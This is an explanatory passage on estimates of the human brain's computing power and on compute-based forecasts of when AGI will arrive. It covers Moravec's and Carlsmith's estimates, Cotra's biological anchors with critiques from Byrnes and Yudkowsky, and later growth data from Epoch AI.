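The comparison also depends on how well people could program computers to play chess in 1997. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, while Deep Blue had examined about 200 million. If Moravec had used the phone for his check, his estimate of the brain's computing power would have been thousands of times lower. In the condition C ≥ R(K), Deep Blue's speed gives R for chess at one level of K, and R has fallen greatly since then.

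### A budget that would be enough

Joseph Carlsmith made a much more thorough attempt in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive.

Carlsmith looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, rather than the minimum. He compared the task to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge anyone has seen is made of steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to do the steel's job, but a better design might need far fewer.

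Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power in four ways. He added up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms, and he scaled up from a part of the brain whose function machines can already perform, as Moravec had done. He also used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, and compared how fast brains and computers move information. He relied mostly on the first method.

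### Counting spikes at synapses

The basic event in this calculation is a spike arriving at a synapse. The cost of modelling all such events is

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13

high: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17

The firing rate is lower than in most earlier estimates, which often assumed about 100 spikes a second. Neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all of them to do so. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. He estimated an average of 0.16 for the cortex. Electrode recordings may have overstated the rate because researchers tend to record from active cells.

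The low figure of one FLOP per spike assumes that a spike only raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, a change a computer can calculate with one addition. The addition can be imprecise because synapses seem to store only a few bits each, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be adequate. A spike's effect actually rises and fades over several milliseconds, and one published estimate allows 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers that and leaves some room for processes nobody understands yet.

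The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The cost depends on the model, as this table shows for 10^11 neurons.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking neuron | 13 | 1,000 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations | 120 | 10,000 | 10^17 |
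| Deep network trained to copy a cortical neuron | 2 × 10^7 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^21 |

The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, from 1952, describe the currents through a nerve cell's membrane. Carlsmith thought they contained more detail than a computer would need to match what people can do, and expected many computational neuroscientists to agree. He therefore used the computing power needed to run them as the top of his range for firing as well.

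The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain learns. Training an artificial network by the usual method takes about twice as much computation per step as running it without learning. Several of the experts Carlsmith interviewed thought 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would be enough for learning in the brain, the same range as for the spikes themselves. But Konrad Kording, who co-wrote the microprocessor paper, suggested that neurons may also adjust their ion channels as they learn. There are many more ion channels than synapses, so this would take more computation.

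Carlsmith doubted that the brain's other signals would add much to the computing power required. Neuropeptides travel slowly and reach whole groups of cells, and a neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses only around 3 percent as much energy. Signals like these can matter greatly to behaviour and still take little computing power to model.

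A less visible assumption, how often each synapse is updated, matters more than any of this. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, while many simulations update every synapse at every time step, even without a spike. With millisecond steps and one FLOP per synapse per step, such a simulation already needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, in line with the 10^18 that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for a network of spiking neurons. For the same brain, the two approaches can differ a thousandfold or more in the computation required. Carlsmith regarded the extra updates as an engineering problem and not as something the brain's abilities require.

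### Whether one neuron is a deep network

The best argument for a much higher figure concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input. In simple models they only carry signals to the cell body. Real dendrites can produce spikes of their own, and in one set of recordings from rats they did so five to ten times as often as the cell bodies. Albert Gidon and colleagues (2020) found dendrites in human cortex that respond most to an input of a particular strength and less to a stronger one. A single branch could therefore signal that one of two inputs is active but not both, a computation that textbooks had said required a network with more than one layer.

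David Beniaguev and colleagues measured how complex a neuron is by training artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one large cell from rat cortex. The networks had to predict the cell's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the signals reaching its synapses. This required a network seven layers deep. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the complexity came from that receptor.

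Carlsmith calculated how much computation the deep network requires. Its first layer does about 5.7 million multiplications for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, and the other six layers together do about 3.4 million. Rounding the total to 10 million and counting one addition per multiplication gives 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a brain.

Carlsmith's survey of earlier work lists another estimate of about 10^21, made in 2015 by treating each neuron as a small image-recognition network. Nearly all of that total comes from the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. It would be odd if the cerebellum did almost all the computing, since it has about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but uses less than a tenth of its energy, and a few people born without one have only mild problems with thinking.

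Beniaguev's result is harder to dismiss, but it shows only that a network of that size is enough to copy the cell. His team expected someone to find a smaller one. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues did. Their model was designed to resemble a neuron, with slowly fading internal memories, and had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers. If each of those numbers requires two FLOP every millisecond, a brain of such neurons needs about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so better modelling of the same biology cut the estimate to a thousandth of the earlier figure.

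It is also unclear why anyone would need to copy a neuron so exactly. Simulating a system can take far more computing power than the system could provide, as when a supercomputer is used to predict a hurricane. Beniaguev's team proposed a direct test in which a living neuron is trained on a task that seems to need a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be strong evidence for the higher figures.

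Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, suggested a reason why dendrites might add little. They branch like a tree, so each synapse feeds into only one branch. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a single nonlinear rule costing 10 FLOP, such as firing only above a threshold. That makes 1,010 FLOP. Now divide the inputs among 10 branches that each apply a rule of their own before the cell body combines the results:

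10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The branches let the neuron do more interesting things for about a tenth more computation. Since there cannot be more branches than inputs, the amount of computation could rise about elevenfold at most.

This argument is weaker if one counts synaptic computation only when a spike arrives. At one FLOP per spike, a neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second needs about one FLOP per millisecond. If the neuron also has 100 branches that each need 10 FLOP per millisecond, the branches need about a thousand times as much computation as the synapses. Even then, the total for 10^11 neurons is 10^17 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range.

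### Scaling up from vision

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, revisited Moravec's estimate based on the retina. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adjusts to different light levels, and signals when something expected fails to appear. Deep networks that predict the retina's output on natural images need far more computation than Moravec estimated, around 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina.

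The multiplier from retina to brain ranges from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, mass, volume or energy. Moravec's figure for the retina then gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, and the deep networks give 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith considered the higher range weak evidence that his own was too low. He didn't know how well those networks would scale up to a million nerve fibres, or whether a program using less computation could do the same job.

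He also made an estimate from the visual cortex, using neural networks that name the object in a photograph. An efficient one needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has between 1 and 10 percent of the brain's neurons, and dividing by that share gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is certainly too low, because naming pictures is a small part of what the visual cortex does. If it were a hundredth of the work, the estimate would rise to 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, but nobody knows the real fraction.

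### The limit set by energy

Physics offers a check that doesn't depend on how neurons work. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always produces heat. A memory cell that could have held a 0 or a 1 ends up as a 0 either way, so the cell becomes more orderly, and by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must become less so. The least energy needed to erase one bit is

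E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, this comes to 3.0 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so the number of bits it can erase is at most

20 / (3.0 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 per second

Sandberg got 1.6 × 10^22 in 2016, but he used less than half the correct energy per bit.

Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that a computer needs no more than about one FLOP for every bit the brain erases. An ordinary chip erases many bits in a single FLOP, which supports the assumption. But not every step in a computation has to erase something, and some operations that are very simple in a physical system are complicated in a digital one. For example, two electric currents add together when their wires meet, while a digital adder needs many transistors. Carlsmith didn't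 think the argument was conclusive, though several of the experts he spoke to were quite confident in it.

The real figure is probably far below the limit. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998, from the eyes of blowflies, that nerve cells use between 10^5 and 10^8 times the theoretical minimum energy for each bit. If that held for the whole human brain, the brain would handle roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second, close to Carlsmith's range for FLOP/s. The match could be a coincidence, since bits and FLOPs measure different things and cells in a fly's eye may use energy differently from those in the human cortex.

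### Comparing how information moves

AI Impacts compared brains and computers by how fast they pass signals around a network. Engineers test supercomputers by measuring how many links of a large network they can follow each second, and a spike crossing a synapse is roughly like following one link. AI Impacts estimated that the brain follows between 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 links a second. It then assumed that the brain has the same ratio of links to FLOP as a few supercomputers, which put the brain at about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith mentioned this method only briefly and had not checked the figures. The method's weak point is the ratio, because it depends on how engineers chose to balance communication and arithmetic in those machines, and a brain could be much better at communication than at arithmetic.

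### Where Carlsmith came down

Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain at its tasks. He saw a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He also warned that he was not a neuroscientist and that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

He found the arguments for a figure below his range more persuasive than the arguments for one above it. One argument for a lower figure was that the same method would overestimate the computing power of a chip if the person using it didn't know how the chip worked. Nvidia's V100, a chip for AI work, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip performs about 10^14. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because many transistors work together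 on each operation. Neurons may work together in a similar way. Recordings suggest that the activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons often varies along only about ten dimensions, so a program might be able to track ten numbers instead of thousands of cells.

The analogy shows that the answer depends heavily on the level at which one starts counting, and nobody knows the right level for the brain. It doesn't show that brains waste computation on the same scale.

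Recent writers have stayed near the middle of the range. *Hurtling through 2026* used 10^15 FLOP/s for a ten-year-old's brain. The gaming card Byrnes discusses performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, close to Moravec's last figure.

### Brains and present-day chips

When Carlsmith wrote, a V100 cost about $10,000 and gave 10^14 FLOP/s. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, from 2025, performs about 5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, about five times Carlsmith's middle figure. The computing power of data centres has grown even faster. In 2025 xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 chips of Nvidia's previous generation, which together could perform about 4 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second.

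| FLOP/s assumed for one brain | Blackwell Ultra chips needed | Brains' worth of computing in Colossus |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1/500 | 40 million |
| 10^15 | 1/5 | 400,000 |
| 10^17 | 20 | 4,000 |
| 10^21 | 200,000 | 0.4 |

These are peak speeds, and real programs often reach less than half of them. Even so, a large company can afford enough computing power to match any estimate up to 10^17 many times over. If the brain needs 10^21, the biggest data centres have only recently come within reach of matching a single brain.

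The brain still uses much less power. At 10^15 FLOP/s, it would perform 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, while a Blackwell Ultra drawing 1,400 watts performs about 4 × 10^12. That would make the brain around 14 times as efficient, or 1,400 times if it performs 10^17 FLOP/s.

### What the figure leaves out

FLOP/s measure only arithmetic, and memory can run out first, as it does in large brain simulations. At one byte per synapse, Moravec's assumption, a brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would fill the memory of about 350 to 3,500 Blackwell Ultra chips, although a fifth of one chip could do the arithmetic if the brain's computation takes 10^15 FLOP/s. Moravec expected memory and speed to stay in proportion. By his count, the brain had one byte for every instruction per second, and computers had kept roughly the same ratio throughout their history. AI chips now have far less memory relative to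 their speed. An AGI might need less memory than a brain, but that can't be determined from an estimate in FLOP/s.

Having enough computing power also does not provide the software. At the Hodgkin-Huxley rate of 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* takes only about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s. A mobile phone can do many times that, yet researchers still have no accepted emulation of the worm. Similarly, Carlsmith's figure limits R for AGI only for someone who knows how to use the computation as well as a brain does.

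The figure also leaves out training compute, which can be far larger. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network from 2015, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A chip fast enough to run a finished AGI might need thousands of years to train one. To estimate training compute for her forecast, Ajeya Cotra used Carlsmith's work on running compute as one of her starting points.

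## From computing growth to a date, and how the dates have fared

Forecasters before Cotra mostly ignored training compute. They estimated the FLOP/s of one human brain, extended the falling price of computing into the future, and looked for the year when an affordable machine would be just as fast. If such a machine runs at C₀ in year t₀ and doubles in speed every d years, it matches a brain of B FLOP/s in the year

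t = t₀ + d × log₂(B / C₀)

Grace (2015) quotes a late version of this estimate, which Moravec made in 2009, when a home computer ran at about 10^10 instructions per second. If the brain runs at 10^14, computers had to become 10,000 times faster, which takes 13.3 doublings. Moravec expected this to take 20 or 30 years, which means speed doubling every 1.5 to 2.25 years.

Errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power change the predicted date fairly little. If B is really ten times higher, the date comes 3.3 doublings later, or five to seven and a half years, so people who disagree a hundredfold about the brain can still agree on the date to within about fifteen years. The date could be off by much more if the method's other assumption is wrong, that a machine as fast as a brain will soon be as intelligent.

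### When cheap machines would match a brain

Moravec's first well-known dates come from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which put the brain at 10^13 operations per second and human-level machines about forty years away. By 1998 he had raised the figure to 10^14 and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. Kurzweil used 10^16 in his 2005 book.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected | What happened |
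|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | 2008, by Yudkowsky's reckoning |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 computer | By 2030 | A $700 graphics card did it in 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Cheap machines | 2020s | A $2,000 graphics card did it in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | Supercomputer | About 2010 | 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 computer | About 2020 | That $2,000 card is still about 100 times too slow |

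Moravec's hardware dates were good, and so was Kurzweil's first one. In 2009, Moravec unnecessarily moved his date to between 2029 and 2039, apparently because he thought computing costs had been falling more slowly since 1990. Grace knew of no evidence for a slowdown and found recent prices in line with Moravec's earlier forecast.

Moravec answered the objection that hardware is not software by arguing that the software would follow, because AI programs had tended to improve as fast as researchers got faster machines. He thought McCarthy's generation had gone wrong by trying to program conscious reasoning directly. He believed that most human competence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as a great deal of stored knowledge, and that robots would have to acquire it in stages, as animals did. In December 1999 he predicted robots with the intelligence of a lizard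 by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a person by 2040. That put human-level robots a decade or more after the date he gave for the hardware in his 1998 paper.

Hanson asked in 1998 whether the typical researcher's computer limited the field's progress. If so, he pointed out, the field could speed itself up by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Nobody did quite that, but AI companies have since concentrated computing power on a far larger scale than in 1998. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

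Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He predicted good models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a machine that could pass the Turing test by 2029. Brain scanning fell far behind that schedule, but programs trained on text have passed a short version of the test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. This was an easier test than the one Kurzweil had in mind, since a bet he made in 2002 requires two-hour interviews. Even so, 2029 now looks like a reasonable guess for AGI, although his reasons for it were mostly wrong.

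### Cotra's six anchors

In 2020 Cotra wrote a draft report for Open Philanthropy that based its forecast on the compute needed to train something like a brain, rather than the compute needed to run one. She asked when a project could first afford to train a transformative model, which she defined as one that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on the model's effects, unlike most definitions of AGI, which are based on abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a step-by-step summary of the report.

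Cotra first estimated how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 algorithms. The brain shows that some amount of computation is enough, but there are very different ways to count the computation that "trained" it. Cotra used six of them and weighted each.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a person growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
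| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | All six are much too low | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s. At that rate, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by adulthood, taken as 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also reduced the probability of the lowest values, since AlphaStar, a game-playing program, had already taken about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2019 without transforming the world. This raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

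For the neural-network anchors, she assumed that the finished model would run at about the speed of a brain, and calculated its training as

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person would in one second, such as three or four words of text. The middle term is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. The horizon may be as short as one sentence for a true-or-false question about that sentence, but it could be years for running a company. Cotra allowed anything from one second to a billion seconds and considered this the largest uncertainty in the report.

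A rough calculation for the medium horizon shows how the numbers become so large. Her finished model runs at about 10^16 FLOP/s, and Yudkowsky describes its training as some 10^13 rounds. If each round takes one data point and each point lasts 30,000 seconds, a working day, the total is

10^16 × 3 × 10^4 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^33 FLOP

which is within a factor of ten of her median.

The genome anchor also assumes a model that runs at the speed of a brain, but with far fewer numbers to adjust. It treats training as a search for a good genome, in which each attempt takes years to judge. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed 10^21 animals alive at any time, with the average one computing about as much as a nematode worm. Over a billion years, her median of 10^41 implies about 3,000 FLOP/s per animal. As with estimates for people,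 the result depends heavily on whether one counts what the worm computes or what its neurons do. Simulating the neurons with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations would take 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s per worm, which would raise the anchor to about 10^46.

### From FLOP to a year

The second step was to estimate when anyone could afford so much computation. Cotra expected a rapid scale-up until 2025 and slower growth afterwards. From then on, the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a million-fold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the richest country. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, with a limit that depended on the anchor. Together, these make effective compute grow each year by a factor of about

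2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) = 1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5

GPT-3, the largest language model in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra's median estimate of the requirement is near the medium-horizon anchor, or about 10^35 FLOP when rounded up. The gap is twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 30 years to close at 2.5 times a year. The full model, which combines whole probability distributions, produced a similar result, with a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

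She thought the early probabilities were too high, because data, testing or regulation could delay a project that had enough computing power. She thought the late ones were too low, because by 2075 somebody would probably have found a completely different way to build transformative AI.

The report influenced people deciding how to spend money on AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that he found no other forecast of transformative AI as informative. His own median estimate for its arrival was around 2060.

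### Byrnes's case for the lowest anchor

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes argued that it deserves much more if the brain uses an undiscovered learning algorithm that differs fundamentally from deep neural networks and is simple enough for people to understand.

Cotra gave two reasons for the low weight. First, neural networks with brain-like abilities seemed to need far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Byrnes answered that this was a fact about neural networks, and that an algorithm like the brain's should need about as much data as a brain does. Second, 10^24 FLOP cost only about $10 million in 2019, so some company should already have built transformative AI if that much computation were enough. Byrnes replied that a company would also need the right algorithm.

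Byrnes also objected to the thousandfold penalty for human engineering. He thought it counted the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s already describes what a computer would need to do the brain's work. He compared this to electricity use. At 5 billion FLOP per joule, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s draws 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain. Nobody would then multiply that by another thousand, to 200 megawatts, on the grounds that machines are less efficient than animals.

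If anything, Byrnes expected the correction to go the other way. For example, 30 neurons in a ring might keep a rhythm by passing a wave of activity around it. A programmer who understands the circuit can replace it with a sine function, which takes far less computation than simulating the neurons. He thought that once researchers had the algorithm, they could plausibly reach transformative AI in under ten years, with a final training run costing less than $10 million. He compared this to the seven years from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019.

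The argument about double counting holds if the programmer has the brain's algorithm. But Cotra was estimating what 2020 methods would need, and for those the penalty partly reflects how much worse they learn than a brain does. David Schneider-Joseph found a different fault with the penalty, which Scott Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they are weak evidence of how good algorithms were in 2020. Yet the model counts algorithmic progress from that year, so if algorithms improve threefold a year, dating the estimate five years wrong changes the requirement by a factor of 243.

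Developers have since used much more than 10^24 FLOP to train single models without producing a transformative one. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor for neural networks, but not against Byrnes's version, because it depends on a discovery that hasn't happened.

### Whether the brain's bill applies to machines

Yudkowsky rejected every anchor of this kind because a machine need not use computation the way a brain does. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 essay on the dispute, illustrates this with power consumption. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would infer that AGI will arrive when computers can do impressive things on 20 watts.

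In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argued that brains are wasteful because they are young by evolutionary standards. The enzyme that makes fuel for cells is more than 1.5 billion years old and almost perfectly efficient. Neurons are much younger, and he estimated that they use about half a million times the minimum energy that physics allows. The mental software for general intelligence is younger still, so he thought it very unlikely to be even 1 percent efficient.

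The electricity comparison is unfair in one respect. Intelligence doesn't seem to depend on wattage, whereas AI systems have become more capable fairly steadily as developers used more computation to train them, so computation is a sensible thing to forecast. But an anchor also has to supply a conversion rate between a brain's FLOP and a machine's. The trend doesn't establish that rate, and Yudkowsky is right that an estimate of it could be off by many orders of magnitude.

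Karnofsky argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that Cotra's dates should be read as a soft upper limit rather than a precise forecast. If the world can afford to build transformative AI by brute force in some year, he reasoned, someone will probably have built it by then, either that way or more cheaply. A new kind of AI could only make the real date earlier. Yudkowsky replied that the dates set a limit only if the brute-force method works. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up and trained by the methods of the time, would level off not much beyond GPT-3.

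Today's models are far more capable than GPT-3 and still use transformers. But developers also began rewarding correct solutions in training and letting models reason at length before answering, so nobody has tested exactly the case that Yudkowsky described. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, Alexander treated these changes as a kink in a mostly smooth trend and saw no sign of the new paradigm that Yudkowsky had expected. Some readers thought the switch to long reasoning was that new paradigm, since it produced large gains from something that Cotra's model didn't include.

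Karnofsky's upper limit has not failed so far, but it is consistent with AGI arriving either next year or in 2045. Cotra, by contrast, called her dates a rough central estimate, neither especially cautious nor especially aggressive, so it is fair to ask how accurate that estimate has been.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that her median forecast was exactly thirty years away. Charles Platt had joked that AI is always forecast to be thirty years away, and Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast had also put it thirty years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the rule only loosely and that "a few decades" had been a good answer for the past few decades. A 1988 forecast of AI in the 2010s or 2020s does look better than the common view at the time that nobody needed to think about it.

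### What the model got wrong

Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with what had happened, using a 2025 review by John Crox and measurements from Epoch AI. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7, as physical computation grew by a factor of 3.6 and efficiency by a factor of 3.0. Their forecasts were close on spending and chip prices, but they had expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, and they improved by about 200 percent.

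That one error explains about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. Its effect on the date is easy to work out. To close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude at a constant rate takes

12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years

12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years

so the date moves from 2042 to 2032. Neither is Cotra's 2052, because her growth slowed after 2025 to about 2.5 times a year. Crox's own review also gives 2.5 as the growth in Davidson's original model, and about 12 for the real figure. The table applies all three rates to Cotra's anchors, starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and ignoring her limits on growth.

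| Requirement in FLOP | 2.5 times a year | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 (lifetime) | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| 10^32 (short horizon) | 2043 | 2036 | 2029 |
| 10^33 (genome) | 2045 | 2038 | 2030 |
| 3 × 10^34 (medium horizon) | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| 10^35 (the example above) | 2050 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10^37 (long horizon) | 2055 | 2045 | 2034 |
| 10^41 (evolution) | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

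The choice of anchor matters less when computing grows faster. If computing grows 2.5 times a year, the short-horizon and evolution anchors give dates 22 years apart, but if it grows 10.7 times a year, the dates are less than nine years apart.

Cotra had warned that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time" on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't aim at it directly as they can at a fixed benchmark. If she had used 16 months, the simple calculation would have given 2044 instead of 2050. Later research showed that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones,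 where researchers have found fewer of the possible improvements.

Others had noticed this weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model, despite its many parts, depended on one or two numbers she had barely investigated, though he mainly objected to her assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. With two more years of data, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also said the model was too confident because it used single values for such rates. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast that Alexander considered current in 2026.

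Cotra revised her forecast in 2022, before most of these measurements existed. She moved her median date for transformative AI to 2040 and gave a 15 percent chance of it arriving by 2030. She attributed the change mainly to more thinking and conversation and only partly to events.

### Whether the requirement was wrong too

Alexander argued that the anchors were still sound and that the error came from one growth rate. He wrote that correcting the growth figures in Davidson's model brings AGI forward to 2030, but the review he relied on is less favourable to this view.

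Unlike Cotra's model, Davidson's includes AI speeding up research on chips and algorithms. According to Alexander, this moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Crox started from a version of Davidson's model in which AI could do every economically valuable task by about 2040. Using Epoch AI's faster growth rates moved that date to late 2034. Lowering the training requirement instead moved it to 2032, so the requirement mattered slightly more than growth in this model. Making both changes moved it to late 2028, or an average of 2030 across his scenarios.

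Crox based his lower requirement on what existing AI systems could do. He judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, and that training them had taken about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured in 2022 algorithms. Davidson had guessed that going from 1 percent to 100 percent of tasks would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting at 2.5 percent leaves a little over five, so Crox put full automation at 2 × 10^32 FLOP, compared with Davidson's 10^36. With 2020 algorithms, the requirement would be about nine times higher, or 2 × 10^33, which is below Cotra's medium-horizon anchor but well inside her range. The weak points are the 2.5 percent, which Crox called hard to ground in evidence, and Davidson's six orders of magnitude, which nobody has measured.

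His scenarios can already be partly checked. In the most aggressive one, AI can do all tasks by the end of 2026, which has not happened. In that scenario, AI also does most of the research for some mathematics and computer science papers soon after the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, a quarter of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial part of the research. Progress in mathematics has therefore been closer to his aggressive scenario than progress in the economy as a whole.

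Critics of Cotra's method go further than Crox. They argue that the training requirement was always the hard part, and that averaging several guesses about it doesn't help unless the guesses have some connection to the answer. Averaging and multiplying rough figures works well for ordinary estimates because the errors partly cancel. If five factors are each off by a factor of about two, their product is typically off by less than a factor of five, but the error has no such limit when one of the factors may be meaningless. The critics' favourite example is the evolution anchor, whose total comes almost entirely from worms that have little to do with how human intelligence evolved. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out. The anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours or days gives nearly the same date by itself as all the anchors combined.

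They also suspect that Cotra started with a respectable-sounding date. If she had found a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep that date. Alexander doubted this, since there was almost no other study of algorithmic progress she could have chosen. But her 2022 revision made about five changes that shortened her timeline, and none of them simply raised that rate. A reasonable person could evidently have reached an earlier date in 2020 with the same evidence.

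Forecasters who build on Cotra's framework have largely stopped using biology to estimate the compute required. The group behind the AI Futures Model forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the original model estimated the compute this would require from METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete, based on the time a person needs for it. These measurements have an advantage over brain-based estimates because they come from the systems whose progress is being forecast, but extrapolating from tasks that take hours to tasks that take months can also fail.

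### Growth in late 2026

Physical computation has grown even faster than Alexander's figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which together imply 5.2-fold annual growth in compute. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With algorithms improving threefold a year, that is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020. This exceeds the lifetime anchor and is about halfway, in orders of magnitude, from GPT-3 to 10^35.

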